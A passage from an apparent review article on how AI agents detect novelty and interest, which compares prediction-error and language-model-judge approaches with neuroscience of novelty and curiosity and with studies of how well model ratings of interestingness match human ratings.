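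The project's web page, *EM-LLM* (2025), describes this as a strong correlation, which overstates the result. Fountas and colleagues chose their distance measure after finding that standard correlation and simpler distances showed very little difference between the methods. They also used only as many human boundaries as the model had produced, so the comparison can't show whether the model divides a podcast into many more events than people do.

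An independent test found that EM-LLM's memory differs clearly from human memory, even though its event boundaries are human-like. Pink, Saxena and Toneva used answers from 97 people who had recently read Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* in *Evaluating Models of Naturalistic Episodic Memory*. The readers saw pairs of short passages and said which came first in the book. Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as the readers when it had the whole novel in its prompt. With EM-LLM, the same model did no better than chance, even when it retrieved the right events. Pink and colleagues think the retrieved events probably lack information about when they occurred.

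### What a judge and a prediction error can each detect

Suppose a user says "I can't eat nuts" in the middle of a long chat about recipes. The words are easy to predict in that setting, so the prediction error may stay low. A judge can use general knowledge about allergies to recognise that the remark matters.

Suppose a shop's assistant program has recorded 200 deliveries, all at eight in the morning, and today's delivery arrives at noon. A judge that reads only "The delivery came at noon", without the earlier deliveries, will probably rate the event as mundane. A model with the earlier deliveries in its context would give "noon" a low probability, so its prediction error would rise. But prediction error also rises for details that may not be interesting, such as an unusual surname or a typing mistake.

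Some systems combine the two kinds of signal. *HiMem* (2026) starts a new memory when the topic of a conversation changes or when something surprising happens, such as a shift in emotion or intent. This led to better recall than dividing by topic alone. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026) makes Bayesian surprise one of five factors in an importance score, with a weight of 0.20. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, surprise can add at most 0.20 to an event's score.

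*PsychoAgent* (2026) avoids part of this problem by first selecting memories relevant to the situation, then reordering them by emotional significance, so an intense but unrelated memory can't displace a useful one. It still depends on accurate estimates of emotional significance. *Human-Like Lifelong Memory* (Lerma-Torres, 2026) proposes six scores, including novelty, urgency and emotional charge, any one of which can save a memory by itself. A remark that scores 0.9 for emotion and 0.1 for everything else would average 0.23, but the agent would keep it under this rule. Lerma-Torres has not tested the proposal, and the same rule might make an agent keep every frame of static.

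## How brains respond to novelty, and where a judge differs

EM-LLM divides a text into memories at the points where the model's predictions fail. According to an influential theory, failed predictions play a similar role in the brain and also make the resulting memories last longer. A judge is supposed to stand in for people's reactions to what is new and interesting, so it helps to know how those reactions arise.

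### A loop between novelty and memory

In *The Hippocampal-VTA Loop*, Lisman and Grace (2005) proposed that the hippocampus and the ventral tegmental area (VTA) form a four-step loop that controls what enters long-term memory. The hippocampus stores and recalls events. The VTA, in the midbrain, contains cells that release dopamine, a chemical that affects how other cells respond and learn.

1. The hippocampus uses stored memories to predict what comes next, and compares the prediction with what the senses deliver.
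2. If they don't match, a novelty signal travels through several relay areas to the VTA.
3. Cells in the VTA fire in bursts and release dopamine, some of it in the hippocampus.
4. The dopamine helps to strengthen connections between hippocampal cells, so that the memory lasts.

Different experiments support different steps. Recordings suggest that the hippocampus can detect some kinds of novelty in under 100 milliseconds. When rats entered a previously closed part of their cage, dopamine rose in an area that the VTA supplies, but hardly rose if researchers had first silenced the hippocampus's output. In another experiment, weak electrical stimulation strengthened hippocampal connections in rats that had just entered a new cage, but not in rats in a familiar one. A drug that blocks dopamine prevented this effect, and a drug that mimics dopamine produced it even in the familiar cage.

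Dopamine seems to matter mainly for how long a memory lasts. Rats that received a dopamine blocker in the hippocampus could find a reward almost normally 20 minutes after learning where it was, but did much worse after six hours. The novelty signal soon fades. One dopamine cell fired when a door opened, then responded less and less each time it opened again.

Lisman and Grace argue that novelty alone can't be enough for an animal to store a memory, because it meets so many new things that storing them all might overwrite older memories. They suggest that the novelty signal combines with information about salience and the animal's goals. When researchers activated the novelty and salience pathways together, nearly three times as many dopamine cells fired in bursts. Generative Agents adds importance to relevance, whereas the loop Lisman and Grace propose is closer to multiplying novelty by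 relevance, since a new but irrelevant event should trigger little dopamine.

Later work has revised the proposed circuit more than the general idea. *Locus Coeruleus and Dopamine-Dependent Memory Consolidation* (2017) reports that blocking the VTA's dopamine cells while animals explored somewhere new did not remove the memory benefit. It also notes that only about 10% of the VTA cells that connect to the hippocampus are dopamine cells. A more likely source is the locus coeruleus, a small area in the brainstem. According to *Curiosity-driven exploration* (Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, 2023), its cells also release dopamine in new surroundings, which improves memory. The VTA may still handle events that partly resemble earlier ones. A 2026 review, *VTA-forebrain connectivity moderates adaptive behavior*, still describes the original loop as linking novelty detection with learning.

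The evidence in people is weaker. *Novelty Manipulations, Memory Performance, and Predictive Coding* (2020) points out that most of the studies behind the theory put animals in new environments, which is a special kind of novelty. Some experiments found that people learned words better after seeing or exploring something new, but *Novelty Before or After Word Learning Does Not Affect Subsequent Memory Performance* (2019) found no benefit.

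### Why monkeys look for new things

The loop concerns what happens after something new appears. *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking* (Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues, 2022), from the laboratory of the neuroscientist Ilya Monosov, examines how monkeys seek out new things. Four monkeys learned that looking at certain familiar patterns made a new picture appear, while looking at others made a familiar picture appear. They got the same juice at the same time whatever they looked at, but they still turned their eyes sooner to the patterns that led to a new picture.

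The researchers then recorded from 103 individual cells in the zona incerta, a small area deep in the brain. When a new picture had appeared or was on offer, 22 of them were more active and 2 were less active. Of 32 probable dopamine cells, 14 responded more to unexpected juice than to a sign that no juice was coming, but only 1 was more active for novelty. When the researchers temporarily switched off the zona incerta on one side of the brain, the monkeys lost much of their preference for novelty on the opposite side of the screen. Weak electrical stimulation of the same area sped up eye movements toward the opposite side. The prediction that something new was available seems to come from a part of the temporal cortex that handles memory for objects, because cells there signalled it earlier.

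These results suggest that monkeys can seek novelty without treating it as a kind of reward. Human brain imaging seems to conflict with this. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (2008), people who favoured novelty more strongly in their choices also had more novelty-related activity in the midbrain and the striatum, which receives dopamine. But imaging can't separate neighbouring cells, and Modirshanechi and colleagues conclude in their 2023 review that only some dopamine cells respond to novelty.

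The same review argues against modelling the brain as an agent that adds its intrinsic and task rewards together, as Motif's agent does. It favours two systems that learn separately and compete over the next action, because people can switch quickly between looking for information and looking for rewards. *The zona incerta in control of novelty seeking and investigation across species* (Monosov, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2022) describes mammals as seeking or avoiding new objects depending on the context, whereas an agent with a fixed novelty bonus is always drawn to them.

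### Novelty guides exploration and surprise speeds up learning

In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested whether novelty and surprise affect human behaviour differently. Twelve people clicked through a maze of 10 images in search of a goal image. Each image had four buttons. On the seven images that formed the path to the goal, one button led forward, one did nothing and two led to a group of "trap" images. The participants had no indication of whether they were getting closer. Someone clicking at random would need about 10,000 clicks to find the goal, but the participants needed 118 on average.

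The researchers compared several explanations by fitting models to the clicks. The best one assumed that people were drawn to the images they had seen least often. It defined the novelty of an image *s* as

*N*(*s*) = −log [(*C*(*s*) + 1) / (*t* + 11)]

where *C*(*s*) is how many times the person has seen the image, *t* is how many images they have seen in total, and 11 is the number of different images, including the goal. With natural logarithms, after 100 images, one that has appeared 30 times has a novelty of about 1.3, and one that has never appeared has a novelty of 4.7. People kept falling into the traps at first, so the trap images soon became familiar, and looking for rarer images took people towards the goal.

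After the participants had found the goal five times, the researchers swapped two of the images without telling them. The participants adapted quickly and kept using what they knew about the rest of the maze. The model could explain this only if surprise increased the learning rate, which is how far each new observation changes what a person has learned. In this account, people seek novelty much as they seek a reward, while surprise signals that their knowledge is out of date. This distinction between the roles of novelty and surprise depends on a model fitted to only 12 people.

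A larger follow-up, *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), added a version of the noisy TV. The researchers analysed data from 57 people exploring a maze where one button led to 50 images that appeared in random order. The maze had three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers made two of them almost impossible to reach. People who had found the 2-franc goal therefore had a reason to keep searching, while people who had found the 4-franc goal did not.

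The 2-franc group kept returning to the random region, and their searches got no shorter over the next four rounds. Some of the 4-franc group also went back. They were probably not just lost, since 30 of the 57 participants could later draw the whole route from the traps to the last image before the goal. An agent that sought information would eventually have stopped seeking out the random region. A model of novelty seeking fitted people's choices better than models based on information gain or surprise.

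This complicates the case for a judge that dismisses the flickering screen in the dungeon. Its verdict may match what people would say about random static, but people can still spend a long time on randomness. The comparison is loose, though, because 50 distinct pictures give a person more to look at than static does.

### Neither too predictable nor too random

Babies seem better at ignoring randomness. In Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin's *The Goldilocks Effect* (2012), infants aged seven and eight months watched a box on a screen repeatedly rise to show whether a toy was behind it. In some sequences the toy was almost always there, and in others it came and went. The researchers calculated how improbable each event was, given what the baby had already seen, and recorded when the baby looked away.

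Babies were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very improbable. They were least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits of surprise, or a probability of about 42%. A reward for prediction error alone would favour the least probable events, so it doesn't fit this pattern. The effect was small in this experiment and larger in a second one with three boxes.

A preference for intermediate difficulty could come from tracking learning progress. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested this by having 382 adults guess which foods cartoon monsters liked. Three of the four monster families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth chose its food at random. After practicing with each family, participants made 250 guesses and could switch families whenever they wanted.

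Half of them were told to learn as much as possible for a test, and they spent 37% of their guesses on the random family, more than on any other. The other half had no such goal and spent 23% on it. Wanting to learn can therefore lead people to waste time on something unlearnable, perhaps because they take a low success rate as a sign that they need more practice.

The researchers then tried to predict each person's choices from their recent success rate on each family, their learning progress, or both. They measured learning progress as the change in success rate within the last 15 guesses. The model with both measures was best for more than 70% of participants. People whose choices depended mainly on learning progress avoided the random family more than those who relied mainly on success rate, and more of them mastered all three learnable families (64% compared with 35%).

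People who are sensitive to learning progress do not always seek it, however. The average weight people gave it was close to zero (0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64), so some people must have tended to leave a family while they were improving. The evidence in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) is more consistent. People stayed longer with material when they were making more progress, and when they moved on, both expected progress and novelty influenced their choice.

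It is still unclear how the brain would calculate learning progress. *The Curious U* (2025) notes that the theory doesn't specify one mechanism, and several different calculations would fit it. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that people are no less curious about something when they expect it to take more time and effort. If a judge copies human curiosity closely, an agent may need a separate estimate of the time and effort each task will take.

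### Curiosity also improves memory for other things

*The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* summarises an experiment by Gruber and colleagues (2014) on how curiosity affects memory. People read trivia questions and saw an unrelated face while they waited for each answer. They later remembered more answers to the questions that had made them curious, and had better memory for the faces shown during those waits. These benefits were associated with more activity in the hippocampus and the dopamine areas of the midbrain, and with stronger links between the two while people waited.

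*Temporal proximity to the elicitation of curiosity is key for enhancing memory* (2021) found that curiosity improves memory for a face more when the face appears close to the moment that arouses curiosity. Differences in how alert people were or how pleasant they found the faces did not explain this.

Curiosity's effect on memory has held up better than the proposed brain mechanism. *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning of naturalistic dynamic stimuli* (2024) used videos of magic tricks and found that curiosity improved memory in three experiments, whether or not people could earn money. The dopamine loop was active when curiosity helped people remember, but so were large parts of the cortex. The researchers found no sign that curiosity and money affected the loop in the same way. *Neural responses to state curiosity in young children* (2026) found no difference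 between children's more and less curious moments in the hippocampus or in the part of the striatum most often linked to reward.

### Herd's proposal

In 2023, Seth Herd, a cognitive scientist who had long studied how the brain makes decisions, proposed that calls to a language model could stand in for some of the brain's evaluative circuits. He was writing about agents such as AutoGPT, an early program that repeatedly prompts a language model to plan, act and check its work.

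In Herd's account of the brain, the cortex predicts what will happen. The basal ganglia, a group of areas deep in the brain, learn which actions turn out well or badly in which situations. The dopamine system acts as a critic. It estimates how good an outcome will be and compares the estimate with what happens. A program could get similar estimates by asking a language model how well an action is likely to work and how risky it is, then converting the answers into numbers.

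Herd sketched a rule for using these numbers. The agent takes the expected reward, subtracts the risk and adds the time pressure. If the result is below 5, it makes another prediction before deciding. With a reward of 6, a risk of 4 and a time pressure of 1, the result is 3, so the agent would make another prediction. If the time pressure rose to 4, the result would be 6 and the agent could decide.

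Herd gave two main reasons to expect this to work. The first was that language models had already provided useful reward estimates for training another model to negotiate. The second was that, although the brain's circuits are very complicated, Herd thought much of their benefit comes from how a few systems work together, and that short messages in English could carry enough information between those systems. Herd thought experiments were needed to find out whether the brain's method would help an agent.

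Motif and similar systems have since supported part of the idea by showing that agents can learn from rewards that a language model supplies. Herd also thought that models couldn't stop to think before an important decision, but some models now reason at length before answering. The proposal is about how good an action is, though, not how novel or interesting an event is. It comes closest to novelty when it suggests that an agent stuck in a loop could ask the model whether the recent past seems repetitive. It also doesn't explain how the critic improves. The brain's critic learns whenever its estimate is wrong, while a prompted model gives the same kind of estimate next time unless someone retrains it or tells it what happened.

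### Comparing a brain with a judge

A brain detects novelty by comparing an event with what that person or animal has experienced, while a judge relies on what it learned from many people's writing. It has read about thousands of keys, so a key isn't new to it, even if the agent has never seen one. Designers can largely fix this by including a selection of the agent's history in the prompt, as OMNI does with its list of mastered tasks. The judge still has to work out how the event would seem to an observer without its knowledge, which is hard for people too. The mismatch is smaller if the agent and the judge are the same language model, because the agent then starts with the same knowledge of keys.

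The brain's response also fades automatically with repetition. Motif needs its count to get a similar effect, and that count works only for identical messages. In the brain, by contrast, something is less novel to a person if it resembles things they often meet, and it becomes more novel again as they forget, according to the 2023 review by Modirshanechi and colleagues. A designer could imitate both effects by measuring how similar an event is to the agent's stored memories and giving older memories less weight, so this difference also comes from how designers build the system.

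Speed is a problem only for large judges. Some cells respond to novelty in under 150 milliseconds, and a brain does this all day with little extra energy. At the price SENSEI's researchers paid, an agent making ten comparisons a second would spend $72 an hour. Distillation removes most of this cost, but the reward then goes out of date unless the system keeps consulting the large model, as ONI does.

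A judge may receive much less information than a brain does. In mice, novelty can change the brain's response to a smell just one connection past the receptors in the nose, long before the animal could identify the smell. Models that process images or sound recover much of the information that captions leave out. But a model can't judge an event interesting if the designer never sends it the relevant frame or sensor reading, so someone has to decide in advance which kinds of information might matter.

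The effect on learning is harder to reproduce. In the brain, the same signal that marks an event as new can also strengthen the memory of it, and surprise can change how much a person learns from what happens next. A judge's rating doesn't change the judge, but it can affect the agent's learning if the agent treats it as a reward. A reward mainly teaches the agent which actions to repeat. A designer could instead use the rating to set the learning rate, so that the agent learns more from events the judge finds important. The agent could also store whatever happened around those events, as people did with the faces in the trivia experiment. This is possible in principle for an agent that keeps learning, but an agent built on a language model with fixed weights can change only what it stores and retrieves.

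Bodily needs are the closest thing to a difference in principle between a brain and a language model judge. The salience pathway in Lisman and Grace's account receives signals from the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger and thirst. What a brain treats as important can therefore change with the state of the body. A language model has no body, but a designer can tell it that the agent's battery is low or that a character in a game is starving, and it can then rate a charger or food more highly. That may be enough for choosing what the agent does. The designer still has to list the needs and decide how much each one matters, which evolution did for animals. Many agents have no needs of their own, so someone has to decide whose needs the judge should consider.

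### Quick reactions and considered opinions

People who hear a crash behind them turn round before deciding whether it is interesting, and may later say, if asked, that it was nothing. Language models learn mostly from what people write after they have had time to think, and researchers usually test them against ratings people give on request. A model judge could therefore match people's stated interest very well and still miss the events that would have made them look.

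It is uncertain how often people's ratings of interest differ from their choices. In the experiment by Ten and colleagues, people said they were more interested in the activities they had spent more time on, so their ratings and choices broadly agreed. The people who returned to the random images after finding the 4-franc goal may be a counterexample, but we can't tell from their clicks whether they would have called the images interesting. A single rating of one event also can't measure lasting interest, which Ten and colleagues distinguish from momentary curiosity and which can develop over years as a person learns more about a subject.

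An agent probably needs something like a considered opinion to choose what to learn next, but it needs the quick reaction to notice when something has gone wrong. One way to get both is to run a predictor that uses little compute all the time and call the judge only when a prediction fails. In the dungeon, the predictor would react to the tenth key because the floor was bare a minute ago, and the judge could then infer who might have left it there. The predictor would also react to the random static, but the judge could flag that screen for the agent to ignore from then on.

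## Studies comparing model ratings of interest with human ratings

The most direct way to test a model's judgment of interest is to ask people and models to rate how interesting the same items are. The raters have time to think, so their ratings measure considered opinion. Researchers have run such tests on mathematics problems, board games, photographs, research ideas and technical documents, with models released between 2022 and 2025.

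### Average ratings of problems and games

Mishra and colleagues paid 63 online workers who enjoy mathematics to rate competition problems. They took eight problems from American school contests and wrote a variant of each, for example by changing the size of the numbers or removing a step. One original asks for the 10th number when someone counts backward from 100 by 7s, and its variant asks for the 5th. They added a harder algebra problem and the sum 28 + 13 as checks, for a total of 18 problems. Each worker thought about 10 problems for at least a minute apiece, then rated how interesting and difficult the problems were from 0 to 100. Twelve language models got almost the same instructions and rated every problem 20 times.

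The *R*² between the models' average ratings of interest and people's ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. It was highest for the Mistral models, including a small one from 2023, but most Mistral models matched people's ratings of difficulty poorly.

The best model's score is above the 0.72 between two halves of the workers, but this doesn't make the model better than any human-based limit. Averages from half the workers are noisier than averages from all of them, so a judge that knew the true average opinion would score above 0.72 against the whole group. The usual correction starts from the correlation between the halves, *r* = √0.72 ≈ 0.85, and estimates the reliability of the full group as

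2*r* / (1 + *r*) = 1.70 / 1.85 ≈ 0.92

This is also the highest expected *R*² for such a perfect judge. The best models therefore still fall short of the ceiling, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the interval around 0.72, from 0.53 to 0.87, puts the corrected ceiling anywhere from 0.84 to 0.97.

The interval is wide because there are so few problems, and the variants add little information, since a problem and its variant will often get similar ratings. The sum 28 + 13 also makes the test easier, because a judge can get a respectable score partly by recognising that trivial arithmetic is dull. Suppose a judge's ratings of the other 17 problems are unrelated to people's, and both sets of ratings for those problems have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the judge and the people both rate the sum 50 points below the rest, *R*² is still 0.34.

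Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, described 121 board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe, to more than 450 people who had never played them. For each game, about 20 people rated how much fun it would be, and about 20 predicted its result. The researchers put the same questions to nine models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Many of the games have a correct prediction, which helps explain how models come to differ from people. From GPT-4 to o1 to o3, OpenAI's models became both more accurate and more like people. GPT-5 was even more accurate but less like people. For example, in one game on a 3 × 3 board, the first player places two pieces on the opening move. On a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), GPT-5 predicted 1 for the first player and people predicted 0.54. GPT-5 is right, because the first player can force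 a win.

Models that rated how fun a game was without first writing out their reasoning matched human ratings poorly. Models that reasoned first did better, but more advanced ones did not reliably match people more closely. A game that a strong player solves immediately may still be fun for a beginner, so a strong judge has to imagine a weaker player, which GPT-5 seems to do poorly. When Collins and colleagues told the models to assume perfect play instead of reasonable play, o3's predictions moved much closer to the correct results. GPT-5's predictions barely improved, apparently because it had already assumed nearly perfect players. An agent that is still learning is also a weak player, so a more capable judge could misjudge what would interest it.

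### Asking for a comparison instead of a rating

Abdullahu and Grabner (2025), in *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, found that a badly chosen question can make a test of agreement meaningless. They asked online workers and several models whether each of 1,000 Flickr photographs was interesting. At least four of the five workers gave the same answer for 91.9% of the photographs, and for 99.9% of those the answer was yes. GPT-4o agreed with the workers on 93.6% of these photographs, but a judge that always answered yes would have agreed on 99.9%. A yes-or-no question may also have made the judge in OMNI-EPIC more lenient.

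The researchers then asked five workers which photograph was more interesting in each of 2,500 pairs. They asked GPT-4o the same question, showing it every pair in both orders. For 36% of the pairs, it picked whichever photograph came second both times, and the researchers discarded those pairs. On the rest, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of workers 66.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 73.8% when at least four of the five workers had made the same choice, and 56.5% when they were more divided.

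An agent can't always discard a decision when its judge is inconsistent. If GPT-4o's answers on the discarded pairs were no better than guesses, its agreement over all 2,500 pairs would be about 60%. The human answers also have faults, since the workers earned one cent per pair and often explained their choice with only a word or two, such as "Very nice".

Simpler methods came fairly close to GPT-4o. On the pairs where people mostly agreed, choosing the photograph with more comments on Flickr matched their choice 68.0% of the time. Choosing the photograph that a program predicted would be more memorable matched only 35.5% of the time, so choosing the less memorable one would have matched 64.5% of the time. For photographs, at least, memorability is a poor guide to interest, which is a reason not to use one kind of rating for both exploration and memory.

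A small ranking model trained on GPT-4o's choices also predicted people's choices with 73.4% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the same model trained on people's own choices. Distilling a judge's preferences into a reward that takes less compute, as SENSEI does, may therefore lose little of whatever agreement the judge has with people.

### The spread of opinion

Mishra and colleagues also tested how well models reproduce the spread of people's ratings. They compared whole sets of ratings using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the ratings in one set have to move, on average, to reproduce the other set. If both sets contain *n* ratings, the calculation is to sort each set, pair the ratings off in order and average the gaps:

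*W* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>|

Here *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> are the *i*th lowest ratings in the two sets. Suppose four people rate a problem 20, 40, 60 and 80. A model that answers 50 every time has the right average, but its distance from the human ratings is (30 + 10 + 10 + 30)/4 = 20. A model that answers 40, 60, 80 and 100 has the right spread but rates everything 20 points too high, and its distance is also 20. The measure penalises both ratings that are too narrowly spread and ratings that are shifted up or down, so the distance alone doesn't show which error a model made.

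The ratings from two halves of the workers were 9.5 points apart on average. Mistral 7B came closest to the human ratings, at 12.4 points away. The other models were 15.6 to 21.9 points away, with GPT-5 (21.2) and o3 (21.9) among the furthest.

Mistral 7B's result may come more from randomness than from an understanding of how people differ. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. When the researchers lowered it from 1.0 to 0.3, Mistral 7B's distance rose from 12.4 to 19.0, close to most of the other models. People's ratings differ partly because each person has tastes that carry over from one problem to the next, but a model that varies at random reproduces the spread of ratings without representing any particular person's tastes.

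Combining models worked better. The researchers pooled the ratings of every possible group of two or more of the 12 models, 4,083 groups in all. The best group, the three Mistral models and o3, had a distance of 9.07, about the same as the distance between two halves of the workers. With so many groups and only 18 problems, one group could do well by luck, so they also chose groups using some of the problems and tested them on the rest. The distance was still only 9.13, although the best group changed. Pooling helps only if the models' ratings differ, and they are often similar. GPT-5 and o3, for example, had a distance of 20.6 when pooled.

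An agent that averages the pool's ratings loses this benefit, because the average is a single number again. It could instead use the ratings of one randomly chosen member for each decision, so that a thousand agents exploring the same dungeon would not all choose the same room.

Giving one model several identities did not produce varied judgments of photographs, though it would be cheaper than running several models. Abdullahu and Grabner told GPT-4o that it was a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, and in one of two age groups. They removed the pairs where the order of the photographs affected the answer, and for each of the 116 remaining pairs, GPT-4o gave the same answer under all eight identities. The removal may have left mostly easy pairs. Even so, GPT-4o's answers varied much less than people's. When asked five times about the same pair, it gave the same answer at least four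 times for 95.5% of pairs, while four of five workers agreed on only 56.3%.

For some of the board games, one group of people expected a lot of fun and another expected little. Most models did not reproduce this split.

### Difficulty and the reasons for interest

Many of the models seem to treat interest and difficulty as nearly the same thing. Mishra and colleagues calculated *R*² between each worker's ratings of interest and difficulty. It averaged 0.47 and varied widely between workers. For the four models the researchers class as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, it was between 0.90 and 0.96. It was 0.86 for GPT-5 and 0.41 for Mistral 7B, the lowest of the models.

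Part of this gap may come from how the figures were calculated. Each worker's figure is based on single ratings of 10 problems, whereas the models' figures appear to use averages of 20 answers, which reduces random variation and tends to raise *R*². On the other hand, *R*² ignores direction, so a worker who finds hard problems boring adds as much to the human average as one who finds them exciting. People may therefore link interest to difficulty even less than 0.47 suggests.

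A judge that mainly rates difficulty would push an agent toward the hardest tasks. In OMNI, the learning-progress weights would limit how often the agent tried impossible tasks, but an agent that relied on the judge alone could waste most of its time on them.

The 48 Olympiad competitors gave some reasons that have little to do with difficulty. To explain why a particular problem was interesting, they most often chose that the statement was simple and elegant, that the solution was elegant, and that it needed no sophisticated techniques. They also rated how important 11 such reasons were in general, and only two Mistral models came close to matching the range of their ratings. Most problems had only one or two raters because the competitors saw so many different ones, so the researchers couldn't test whether models and people give the same reasons for the same verdict.

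In the study of games, Collins and colleagues had o3 read what six other models wrote while deciding how much fun a game would be. Nearly every answer discussed how challenging the game was and how much strategy it offered, yet the models' ratings differed widely. The models also relied heavily on comparisons with familiar games. The three reasoning models in the group made them in 94% to 99% of their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro played out some moves in 41% of its answers about fun, compared with 11% for DeepSeek R1. Comparison is a sensible shortcut, but it could lead a model to overlook what makes a new game different.

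GPT-4o and people sometimes judged photographs by different features too. All five workers preferred a picture of a bird to one of an insect, with comments such as "I like birds". GPT-4o chose the insect every time because it was an intricate metal sculpture, a detail the workers may not have noticed.

### Judging what a model has written

Agents often use judges to rate material that the same model or another model produced. OMNI-EPIC's judge rates tasks that Claude invented, and the AI Scientist scores its own research ideas. A judge's agreement with people on human-written material may not carry over to model-generated material.

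Mishra and colleagues asked Mistral 7B, Qwen 235B Thinking and o3 to each write 30 interesting contest problems. They discarded 12 invalid problems, all written by Mistral 7B, and selected 24 of the rest. Fifteen new workers rated each problem without knowing that a model had written it. The three models' problems got similar average ratings, from 59 to 63 out of 100, so models can write problems that people find reasonably interesting.

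The models were much worse at predicting which of the model-written problems people would prefer. On the human-written problems, the correlation between models and people was between 0.69 and 0.88 (the square roots of the *R*² values above). On the model-written ones, the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, reached only 0.336, which is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.109). The models that matched people best on human-written problems did not tend to do so on model-written ones, so the researchers could not have picked a good judge in advance.

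With only 24 problems, the true correlation for GPT-OSS-120B could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below 0 to about 0.65. The test was also harder than the first. It contained nothing as obviously dull as 28 + 13, and with 15 raters per problem, the 95% intervals around people's average ratings were often more than 25 points wide. Some human preferences are hard to explain. One of the highest-rated problems, with an average of 75, is a mechanical exercise written by Mistral 7B that involves solving two pairs of equations and finding a remainder.

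There is also a reason to expect a real drop. The models wrote these problems to be interesting, so each one probably has the features that models associate with interest. The remaining differences between the good problems and the dull ones may be differences that models don't detect.

*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) has far more data on model-written material. GPT-4 wrote proposals for joint projects between researchers in Germany's Max Planck Society, and 110 research group leaders, nearly all in the natural sciences, rated proposals written for them on a scale from 1 to 5. The 4,451 ratings averaged 2.40, and the most common rating was 1. About a quarter of the proposals got a 4 or 5.

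GPT-4o then tried to predict which proposals the leaders had liked. It compared proposals two at a time, using the titles of the leaders' recent papers as a guide to their interests, and chose the proposal it expected to interest its evaluator more. The Elo system, which ranks chess players by their wins and losses, turned tens of thousands of these choices into a single ranking.

Given one proposal rated 4 or 5 and one rated lower, GPT-4o ranks the higher-rated one first 67.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the older GPT-3.5 and 50% for guessing. This percentage is called the AUC. If the ranking scores follow bell curves, 67.4% is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.27, similar to the best result on the model-written mathematics problems. This time the sample is large enough to show that the correlation is real, though weak.

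Part of the weakness comes from the ratings. Only one person rated each proposal, so the effect of a leader's mood that day isn't averaged out, and nobody can calculate how well people agree with each other as a ceiling for the models. But a small neural network trained on the leaders' ratings also predicted them better than chance, with an AUC of 63.2%, without seeing the text of any proposal. It used only data on how the proposal's scientific concepts were connected and cited in earlier papers. Among each method's top five proposals, 49% of the network's choices and 46% of GPT-4o's had received a 4 or 5. Random selection would give a quarter, so an agent that followed either method would do much better than chance but still be wrong about half the time.

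The leaders also did not give higher interest ratings to proposals with higher expected impact. Proposals built on ideas that a program expected to be highly cited scored 2.35, against 2.45 for those built on random pairs of ideas, though the difference could be due to chance. Leaders tended to prefer proposals that involved researchers close to their own field, so a judge that favours combinations of distant subjects may pick proposals that interest them less.

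GPT-5.2, a newer model, has since written proposals for the same kind of test. Six group leaders rated its ideas 2.58 on average, compared with 2.50 for ideas from GPT-4 and 2.47 for ideas from doctoral students who had 10 minutes per idea and no internet. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.2 did not judge ideas, so the result does not show whether newer models are better at recognising what scientists find interesting.

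### What models call important and what they keep

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* compares ratings with each other, as the other studies do, but it also compares what models rate as important with what they keep in their summaries. For each question about a text, such as what treatment a medical trial tested, the researchers broke the answer into separate claims and counted how many the summary supported.

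When a model summarised the same documents again, the importance its summaries gave to each question correlated at 0.96 or more with the first time. Its stated ratings were much less stable, with a correlation between attempts of 0.76 for GPT-4o and only 0.20 for OLMo. Across the models tested, the correlation between what a model rated as important and what it kept in its summaries averaged 0.33.

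A model's summaries can give information more or less weight than the model's own ratings do. Physicians gave a trial's statistical results the top rating of 5. A model rated them 4.0, but their place in its summaries corresponded to only 2.5 on the same scale. Astrophysicists rated a study's broader context 2.4, partly because experts already know it. The model rated it 3.4, and its place in the summaries corresponded to 4.6.

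The researchers describe the match between models and specialists as weak to moderate, which may understate it. Averaged over four types of document, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the specialists' at 0.53, while the specialists' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.37. If the researchers calculated both figures in the same way, as their description suggests, GPT-4o agreed with the specialists more than they agreed with one another.

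The content GPT-4o kept in its summaries had a correlation of 0.25 with the specialists' ratings, hardly better than the 0.22 for summaries put together at random. These figures are for 200-word summaries, and the medical abstracts were only about 290 words long, so even a random selection of their content would have kept most of what mattered.

### From ratings to an agent that acts

The results use different measures, so the figures in the last column of this table can't be ranked against each other.

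| Study | Items | People | Newest judge | Agreement among people | Agreement of models with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, human-written | 18 problems | 63 online workers | GPT-5 | *R*² = 0.72 between halves | *R*² from 0.48 to 0.78 |
| Mishra and colleagues, model-written | 24 problems | 30 online workers | GPT-5 | Wide intervals around averages | *r* = 0.34 at best |
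| Collins and colleagues, fun | 121 games | About 20 per game | GPT-5 | Sometimes split into two camps | Uneven across models |
| Abdullahu and Grabner | 2,500 pairs of photographs | 553 online workers | GPT-4o | At least 4 of 5 agreed on 56% of pairs | 66%, where chance is 50% |
| Gu and Krenn | 2,996 research ideas | 110 group leaders | GPT-4o | Unknown, one rater per idea | AUC of 67%, where chance is 50% |
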